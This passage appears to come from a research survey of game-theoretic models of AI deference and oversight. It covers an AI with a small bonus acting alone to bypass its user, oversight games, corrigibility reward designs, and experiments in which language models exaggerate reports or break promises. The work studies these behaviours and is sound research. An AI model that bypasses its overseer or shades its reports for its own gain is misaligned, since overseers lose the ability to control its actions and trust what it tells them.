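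This outcome does not require the user to reason about the AI. Garber and colleagues also model a human who draws no conclusions from the AI's behaviour and decides by the average payoff given her own observation. They cite experiments in which people who cannot coordinate beforehand reason only one or two steps ahead. In this game, such a user would stop the code on 1.0 and allow it on 2.0, as in the equilibrium just described, and the AI's best response would be to bypass her on legacy code.

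In a worse equilibrium, the user takes a request to mean that the code is legacy, so she allows it only on 1.0. If the code is legacy, the AI waits, which gives it 3/2 instead of the 1 it would get by running the code without asking. If the code is modern, waiting would give it −5/2, so it either switches itself off or runs the code without asking, both of which give it 0 on average. The expected payoff is 3/4, lower than if the AI always waited in silence. Even the smallest positive bonus makes the AI run modern code rather than switch itself off, and this crashes the computer half the time.

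Both equilibria still exist under small biases, the first for bonuses up to 5 and the second for bonuses up to 1. Farrell's neologism test rejects both, because the AI could credibly say "this code is legacy" in the first and "this code is modern" in the second. Full reporting passes the test for any bonus below 1, whereas in the uniform–quadratic model no equilibrium passes at small positive biases.

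### What a small difference can change

The File Deletion Game illustrates a general argument. Suppose that in every outcome the AI's payoff is within δ of the common payoff. If the AI deviates from an optimal policy pair, the common payoff cannot rise. The AI's own payoff was at most δ below the common payoff before the deviation and is at most δ above it afterward, so the AI gains at most 2δ. The optimal pair is therefore at worst an approximate equilibrium.

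The common-payoff equilibrium remains an exact equilibrium if every deviation by the AI lowers the common payoff by at least 2δ. In the File Deletion Game, the deviation that lowers it least is running legacy code unasked, which reduces the expected payoff from 2 to 7/4. The argument therefore guarantees honesty and deference only up to δ = 1/8. The true limit is δ = 1, eight times higher, because the bonus only adds to the AI's payoff, which doubles the limit, and because this deviation changes the outcome in only one of four states, which quadruples it.

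If legacy code on version 2.0 were harmless, with a payoff of 0 instead of −1, an AI with legacy code would get 3/2 whether it waited or acted alone. This tie would leave no margin in favor of waiting, so any positive bonus would make the AI stop deferring, although the user would lose nothing.

A continuum of states usually removes the margin too. In the arm-speed example, a report that is wrong by x lowers the payoffs of both the robot and the operator by x². This loss can be arbitrarily small, so there is no positive δ that every deviation loses by at least. With a small bias, honest reporting is therefore only an approximate equilibrium, and the exact equilibria have much larger losses. If we count a pair of strategies as stable when neither party can gain more than a negligible amount by deviating, the common-payoff optimum is always a limit as the bias goes to zero. The larger losses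 appear when both parties respond to every gain, however small, and to each other's responses.

### A go-or-stop decision that becomes graded

Garber and colleagues assume finitely many states and observations, which is why a margin can exist in their examples. To see what happens without it, suppose that the value of a warehouse grab is r + h. Only the robot knows r, the condition of the shelf, and only the operator knows h, the urgency of the order. Each is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The robot can send messages, and it receives a bonus δ if the grab goes ahead. (This example and its solution are again a calculation, not a published result.)

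The operator can only allow the grab or stop it, but the robot's message affects the cutoff she uses to decide. After hearing the message, she estimates r and allows the grab if the order is urgent enough to make r + h positive. If she estimates r at 0.3, she allows any grab with h above −0.3. The robot would prefer a cutoff lower by δ, so it wants to exaggerate r by δ.

If her cutoff is wrong by x, she makes the wrong decision with probability x/2, and the average harm from a wrong decision is x/2, so her expected loss is x²/4. The loss is quadratic and the bias is constant, so this is the uniform–quadratic model. Halving all distances gives r a range of length 1, a bias of b = δ/2, and the usual loss of (a − t)².

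When the operator had no information of her own, she lost only δ²/4 in the same kind of decision, because the robot could only sway her toward one option or the other. Once she has graded information, honest reporting fails at every positive bonus, and her loss is roughly proportional to the bonus.

The robot has one option that the sender in Crawford and Sobel's model lacks. It can act alone, which amounts to choosing the lowest possible cutoff. A robot that knows the shelf is in excellent condition wants almost every grab to go ahead, and it prefers acting alone to sending the highest message, which the operator also hears from robots with less perfect shelves. If the highest message covers an interval of length L on the rescaled range, the robot acts alone in the top L/2 + 2b. The lower intervals still lengthen by 4b at each step. For the equilibrium with the most messages, this gives:

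| Bonus δ | Messages | Share of states in which the robot acts alone | Operator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 44% | 0.038 |
| 0.02 | 7 | 14% | 0.0034 |
| 0.002 | 22 | 4.5% | 0.00033 |

The share in the third column is close to √δ. Full deference therefore fails at any positive bonus, but the robot bypasses the operator less often as the bonus shrinks. This result falls between two cases from earlier sections. A robot that knows everything stops deferring at even the smallest bonus, while a robot with no private information can keep deferring at a substantial one. The loss is close to δ/6, or b/3, almost the same as in the model where the robot cannot act alone. The robot's solo decisions do little damage because it makes them when few orders would justify a refusal.

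Reversing the direction of the messages does not help. Suppose the operator reports the urgency of the order and the robot decides. Benavoli and colleagues show that a human has no incentive to lie to a robot that shares her payoff. But a robot with a bonus approves too many grabs, so the operator would understate the urgency by δ to compensate, and her own reports would become coarse.

In this example, more messages lead to more deference. At zero bonus with N messages, the robot's best plan is to wait in a fraction N/(N + 1) of its states. It splits the remaining states equally between acting alone, when the shelf is in the best condition, and switching itself off, when the shelf is in the worst. With a single message, which conveys no more than the request itself, the robot waits in half of its states.

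### More messages, less deference

Garber and colleagues prove that deference can also fall when the AI gains a message. Their example has three possible observations for the AI and four equally likely ones for the human. The AI sees A1 or A2 with a small probability p each, and otherwise sees A3. Each entry below is the payoff if the action goes through, multiplied by the probability of the AI's observation:

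| Human sees | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| B2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| B3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| B4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

(The paper has 1 where this table has 1.5. With 1, the pair it presents as optimal for two messages ties with one in which the AI always waits, so the drop in deference is not strict. Raising the entry breaks the tie.)

The expected payoff of a plan is the sum of the entries where the action goes through, divided by four. Without messages, the AI does best by always waiting. The human then allows the action only when she sees B4, which gives 30/4. If the AI instead acted on its own when it saw A3, they would get 29.5/4.

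With two messages, distinguishing A1 from A2 is most valuable, since the human should allow the action on B1 in one case and on B2 in the other. This is worth 15 for each of the two observations. If the AI also waits when it observes A3, it has to reuse one of these messages, and the total payoff is 39/4. If it acts on A3 without waiting, both messages stay precise and the payoff is 39.5/4. The AI therefore stops waiting on A3, its most common observation, and since p can be arbitrarily small, it may hardly ever wait. A third message restores full deference and raises the payoff to 41.5/4.

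| Messages | Best expected payoff | How often the AI waits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | always |
| Two | 9.875 | with probability 2p |
| Three | 10.375 | always |

A bias usually makes reports coarser, but coarser reports do not necessarily mean less deference. In this example, an AI that lost both of its messages would go from almost never waiting to always waiting, and its human would be worse off.

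Better information for the human can have the same effect. In a variant of the File Deletion Game without messages, if the user sees only the first digit of her version number, the AI always waits and the expected payoff is 1. If she sees the full number, the AI runs one of the two types of code without waiting, and the expected payoff is 4/3. Garber and colleagues still think deference is worth tracking separately from the payoff, because the payoff function in such a model may leave out some of what the human values.

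### Oversight games without an exact common payoff

Few off-switch models relax the common payoff and also let the AI hold private information or choose when to ask. Overman and Bayati (2025) study repeated decisions by an AI and a human overseer in *The Oversight Game*. At each step, a fixed policy proposes an action. The AI chooses whether to play it or ask, and at the same time the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. The game has no messages separate from these choices. The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and she oversees. The original off-switch game is the special case with one decision, a human who always oversees, and shutdown as the only remedy.

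Their main theorem says that, under certain conditions, if the AI switches from asking to playing in a single state while the human's policy stays fixed, and the switch benefits the AI, it cannot harm the human. This follows immediately when the two have identical rewards. The theorem also covers games in which, whenever one player alone changes policy, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as a single shared function does, provided that the human has no separate reason to like being asked.

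They then relax the conditions by letting the two players' total expected payoffs differ by up to δ. If the AI prefers playing to asking by more than 2δ, the human also prefers playing. This follows from the same inequality that limited the AI's gain from deviating. When the AI gains less than 2δ by skipping a question, its preference doesn't establish the human's, and skipping may harm the human by up to 2δ.

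Small differences in reward at each step can add up. If each player's reward differs from a shared reward by at most κ per step, and future rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, then each player's total differs from the shared total by at most κ/(1 − γ). Comparing two policies for two players involves four such totals, so a change of policy that benefits the AI can lower the human's total by up to 4κ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, that is 400κ. The bound vanishes as κ goes to zero with γ fixed, but it grows without limit if the players become more patient (γ approaches 1) while κ stays the same.

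Overman and Bayati test unequal rewards in a grid world where the proposed route crosses lava. Both players lose 50 when the AI enters lava, but only the AI loses 0.05 each time it asks, and only the human loses 0.5 each time they oversee. If κ is 0.5 and γ is 0.99, the value they use to train the route, the bound is 200. That equals the loss from entering lava four times, so the bound guarantees very little. The trained players still avoided lava completely. The AI asked at about 40 per cent of steps and the human oversaw at about 32 per cent, so the AI asked without the human overseeing at at least about 8 per cent of steps. When the players shared all penalties, both rates were about 28 per cent.

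Shared rewards do not rule out bad equilibria here either. If the human always trusts, asking lowers the reward without changing the outcome, so the AI should always play. If the AI always plays, overseeing also lowers the reward without changing the outcome, so the human should always trust. Overman and Bayati prove that the safe policy with the smallest penalty for asking and overseeing is an equilibrium when both players consider only safe alternatives, but this does not rule out the unsafe equilibrium. In one of their examples, a user asks an AI to let party guests through a smart lock, without saying which email is the invitation or when access should end. The expected reward is −32 if the AI always plays and the user always trusts, but it is positive if the AI asks and the user oversees at only the two risky steps.

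They also describe a setting without shared rewards in which each question lowers the human's payoff and oversight always means shutdown. The theorem then requires the human to value the proposed action at least as much as the AI does, and a bonus for completed actions violates this condition. If the AI values the action by δ more than she does, and she would stop it with probability q, the AI can lower her payoff by acting alone, by up to qδ minus the loss the question would have caused her.

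Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, takes Garber and colleagues' game with messages from the AI and replaces the common payoff with a weighted sum of five terms, which the AI maximises. The terms reward waiting, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weight on waiting is so large that no combined gain on truth, side effects and the task could make up for failing to wait. Truth in turn outweighs side effects and the task. Waiting and honesty are therefore strictly optimal whatever each side observes, even if the human makes mistakes.

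This design creates the margin that a common payoff may lack. Nayebi proves that if the AI learns its payoff with some error, or plans imperfectly, the probability that it fails to wait, lies, or does something irreversible is at most a constant times the total error. Larger margins make this constant smaller.

In the File Deletion Game, an extra reward d for waiting raises the largest bonus at which the AI defers, from 1 to 1 + 2d. But if d is above 1.5, there is also an equilibrium in which the AI always waits and the user ignores its messages. Her payoff is then 1, less than the 7/4 she would get from an AI that ran legacy code without asking. The reward for truth helps to remove this equilibrium. If the user knows that the AI would lose more by lying than it could gain, she has good reason to believe it when it says the code is legacy. The AI then does better on the task by telling her,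 and her payoff returns to 2. This requires that she know how the AI weighs the truth and that they share a language in which its statements are true or false.

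## 2023 to 2026: which equilibria learning algorithms and language models reach

Theory does not determine which equilibrium two artificial agents would reach as the bias shrinks. Several experiments have had such agents play Crawford and Sobel's game. In some, the agents are algorithms that learn by trial and error from a reward that includes the bias, and in another they are language models whose prompt describes their bias.

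### Two learners and six states

Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, use six equally likely states, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The sender has six messages and the receiver has eleven actions, 0.1 apart. The sender keeps a running estimate of what each message earns in each state, and the receiver keeps a running estimate of what each action earns after each message. Both usually pick the option with the highest estimate but sometimes try others, less often as learning goes on. They don't condition on past rounds, so the receiver can't punish the sender for an earlier misleading message.

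Condorelli and Furlan ran this game 1,000 times at each of 101 biases between 0 and 0.5. Every run settled down, and most settled on an equilibrium. To judge how good those equilibria are, we can calculate the best one available at each bias:

| Bias | States that share a message in the best equilibrium | Receiver loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | none (full revelation) | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | 0.2 and 0.4; 0.6 to 1 | 0.017 |
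| 0.15 to 0.2 | 0 and 0.2; 0.4 to 1 | 0.037 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.067 |
| above 0.3 | all (babbling) | 0.117 |

When the bias is between 0.1 and 0.3, the learners reach either the best equilibrium or the second best. Below 0.1 they do worse than they could, because full revelation is an equilibrium throughout that range but they reach it only when the bias is nearly zero. As the bias rises, they move to less informative equilibria, and by about 0.05 they already use the three messages that are optimal only above 0.1.

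At a bias of 0.05, the most informative equilibrium in the continuous model has borders at about 0.13 and 0.47, which would sort the six states into the same three groups. So at that bias the learners behave much as if the states were continuous, and they approach full revelation gradually even though theory would allow it at once.

Condorelli and Furlan suggest that play switches when the sender is nearly indifferent between two equilibria. That cannot be true of average payoffs, because the sender's average loss is the receiver's plus b², so the gap between two given equilibria is the same at every bias. But the incentive to be honest in a particular state does shrink. Under full revelation, a sender who names the next state up loses (0.2 − b)² instead of b², so honesty is better by 0.04 − 0.4b. This advantage halves as the bias rises from 0 to 0.05, and learners that are still experimenting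 could easily miss it. When Condorelli and Furlan let the algorithms explore for longer, play did come closer to the best equilibrium.

The results were similar with three or nine states and with other loss functions, except when low states were more likely. In that case, the receiver sometimes did worse than if she had ignored the sender, while the sender did better than under babbling. Condorelli and Furlan suspect that ties between the receiver's best actions are the cause, but they have no convincing explanation.

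### A receiver who keeps up with the sender

In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, only the sender learns. The receiver knows the sender's current strategy and responds optimally in every round. The simulations use 21 states and biases of 0, 0.1 and 0.2.

At zero bias, babbling is unstable under learning. If the sender happens to use one message slightly more often in some state, the receiver's response to that message moves slightly towards that state. The message then gives the sender a higher payoff in that state and a lower one in distant states, so the sender learns to use it even more in the first and less in the others. In 1,000 runs that started from babbling, the sender ended with between 98.0 and 99.5 per cent of the possible gain from communication.

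Runs that started from full revelation, at 100 per cent, ended between 98.5 and 99.7 per cent. Because the sender sometimes experiments, the receiver acts a little closer to 0.5 than each message suggests. In states near the ends of the range, the sender then learns to exaggerate towards the nearer end, until several extreme states share a message. If experimentation declines very slowly, the sender nearly always reaches full revelation. The guaranteed share of the gain also approaches 100 per cent as the number of states grows.

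Once the bias exceeds half the gap between states (0.025 here), learning never settles on an equilibrium. In the simulations, the sender groups the highest states together and reports the others almost exactly, but keeps inflating those reports. For each state, it starts using a message that previously indicated a higher one, until it sends the lowest message only through random experimentation. The receiver then treats that message as uninformative and responds with about 0.5, so the sender starts using it for the middle states and the cycle continues. Both parties do better on average than in the most informative equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel's result limits only equilibria, and these cycles exceed that limit, although *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes it as a hard limit that no architecture can exceed.

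Condorelli and Furlan's learners did settle, perhaps because their experimentation fades out completely or because their receiver learns no faster than the sender. The cycles mean that stability can disappear at a tiny bias when the states are finely graded, but there is no sign that the receiver's loss jumps too. The simulations skip the biases between 0 and 0.1, where such a jump would show. In them, the slow schedule that secures full revelation at zero bias lowers the sender's payoff when there is a bias, so designers face a trade-off.

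*Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026) also studies a learning sender and receiver, but its sender commits to a probability of revealing the receiver's best action, which a sender in cheap talk cannot do.

### Language models with a stated bias

*Truthful AI Advisors* tests language models as senders. The first run collected 12,000 messages from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. Each prompt gave the model one of 200 random states, a bias of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12, and a description of the payoffs, then asked for one short message. One version of the prompt was neutral, another told the model to maximise its own payoff, and a third told it that accurate and honest communication was important.

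For each model, bias and prompt, the researchers fitted a statistical rule that predicts the state from the message, and they treated its prediction as the receiver's action because no receiver took part. Since 98.4 per cent of the messages contained a number, the rule used the number where there was one. A rule that used only a general-purpose numerical encoding of the text could not recover the value of a string such as "0.0592", and it made the same messages look almost like babbling.

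The table pools the four models. Information is measured on a scale from 0 (babbling) to 1 (the receiver's action identifies which twentieth of the range contains the state), and t is the state:

| Bias | Information, models | Information, best equilibrium | Receiver loss, models | Receiver loss, best equilibrium | Typical number reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.0004 | 0 | t |
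| 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.0017 | 0.0033 | 0.999t + 0.007 |
| 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.0010 | 0.0132 | 0.994t + 0.035 |
| 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.0035 | 0.0263 | 0.968t + 0.077 |
| 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.0103 | 0.0352 | 0.904t + 0.130 |

The information conveyed falls steadily as the bias rises, with no visible jump at zero, but five biases are too few to show the trend precisely, and the receiver's loss changes less regularly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 conveyed the most information, averaging 0.97 across the biases, and the amount hardly changed with the bias. Llama averaged 0.93, GPT-4o 0.88 and Gemini 0.78.

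The original analysis also estimated that the models used about two intervals at every bias, but this result came from an error in the method. The penalty for each extra interval was 5.3, while the variation to explain was only about 17, so the method would have found two intervals even for a sender using seven. The revised version corrects this.

### Why revealing this much is not equilibrium play

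The models mostly report the state plus their bias. A receiver who knows this can subtract the bias and recover the state, which is why the messages score so high on informativeness. But a sender who expected that subtraction would add the bias twice, so no equilibrium with a positive bias is this informative.

Adding the bias once could still be a sensible choice for a sender who expects to be taken literally, because it then produces exactly the action the sender wants, as it does for the level-1 robot in Miura and Yamashita's hierarchy of beliefs. The equilibrium calculation assumes that the receiver knows the bias and that all states are equally likely, but the prompts include neither assumption. A receiver who took the message literally would lose about b², as if she had delegated the decision, which is less than she would lose in equilibrium.

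Playing the equilibrium would not have benefited the models either. Vagueness hurts the sender as well as the receiver, although *Truthful AI Advisors* describes the payoffs as rewarding it. As in the arm-speed example, the sender loses more in the most informative equilibrium than it would by revealing everything to a receiver who has learned to read its messages. The sender gains only from exaggeration the receiver doesn't expect, and the fitted rule undoes any exaggeration a model makes consistently.

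### Telling the models how many intervals to use

The revised version adds four reasoning models, and an arm in which the prompt tells the sender how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has, but not where the borders are. The table gives the share of messages that named a correct equilibrium interval. In the last column, the prompt gave a number two higher than the true maximum:

| Model | Bias 0.01 | Bias 0.04 | Bias 0.08 | Bias 0.12 | Wrong number given |
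|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98% | 99% | 96% | 84% | 9–35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 80% | 65% | 75% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27% | 28% | 41% | 64% | 0–1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 41% | 45% | 20% | 21% | 0% to 1% |
| Four original models | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some models can work out the borders when the prompt gives the number of intervals. When the prompt gave a wrong number, they rarely answered with the true equilibrium, which suggests that they were fitting intervals to that number. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash still named a true interval fairly often.

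Following the hint also made the reasoning models worse off. At a bias of 0.01, their loss rose from roughly that of a fully revealing sender to that of the equilibrium. A payoff-maximiser facing this receiver would have ignored the hint.

### Honesty, or a lie the models failed to find

These results may mean that training has made the models tend to be honest even when they have a stated incentive to mislead. Alternatively, the models may be willing to mislead the receiver but unable to work out how.

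Simple honesty doesn't fit the models' messages well, because an honest sender would report the state itself. When fitted separately, the four original models each added between 0.05 and 0.08 to the state on average, close to the average positive bias of 0.0625. These include Llama, which answered only 1 of 15 questions about the game correctly. The researchers suggest that Llama may just have echoed the state, but then it would have added nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all 15 questions correctly and also exaggerated.

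Reports under the honesty prompt and the payoff prompt carried almost the same amount of information. This measure can't show whether the honesty prompt made the reports truthful, because a constant exaggeration leaves the amount of information unchanged. The hint about intervals doesn't show this either, because an honest model can send a vague but true message such as "The state is between 0.18 and 0.51."

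Evidence from other games also counts against a general habit of honesty. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), language models made public promises and broke them when that raised their payoffs, most without recognising that they were doing so. This looks more like a failure to think about the listener than a plan to deceive, though a broken promise differs from a false report. Human senders also often reveal more than equilibrium theory allows, as *Truthful AI Advisors* points out, so the pattern needn't come from anything specific to how developers train language models. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* describes an experiment on whether people still reveal too much and exaggerate naively when they can write in their own words instead of choosing a number.

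A better test would tell the model that the receiver knows the bias and will subtract it. A model with a fixed habit would keep sending the same report, while one that had only failed to account for the receiver's reaction should start adding the bias twice. The prompt could then name the message that gives the sender its ideal action. If the model still did not send that message, it would be showing something like honesty, whereas sending it would suggest that the model had earlier failed only to work it out. Repeated rounds with payoff feedback should also distinguish these two explanations, since practice would help a model find a profitable lie but would not give an honest model a reason to tell it.

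All of these tests would use a prompted bias. Lowering the number in the prompt from 0.01 to 0 changes the model's instructions but not what its training rewarded, so a smooth response shows how the model follows instructions. A warehouse robot whose training gave extra reward for completed grabs would have a learned bias, which need not appear in any prompt and whose size its operator might not know. Condorelli and Furlan's algorithms have a learned bias, but they start without a language or any training in honesty. To study a learned bias in a language model, researchers could train one on the biased payoff against a receiver that adapts, and repeat the training with smaller and smaller biases.
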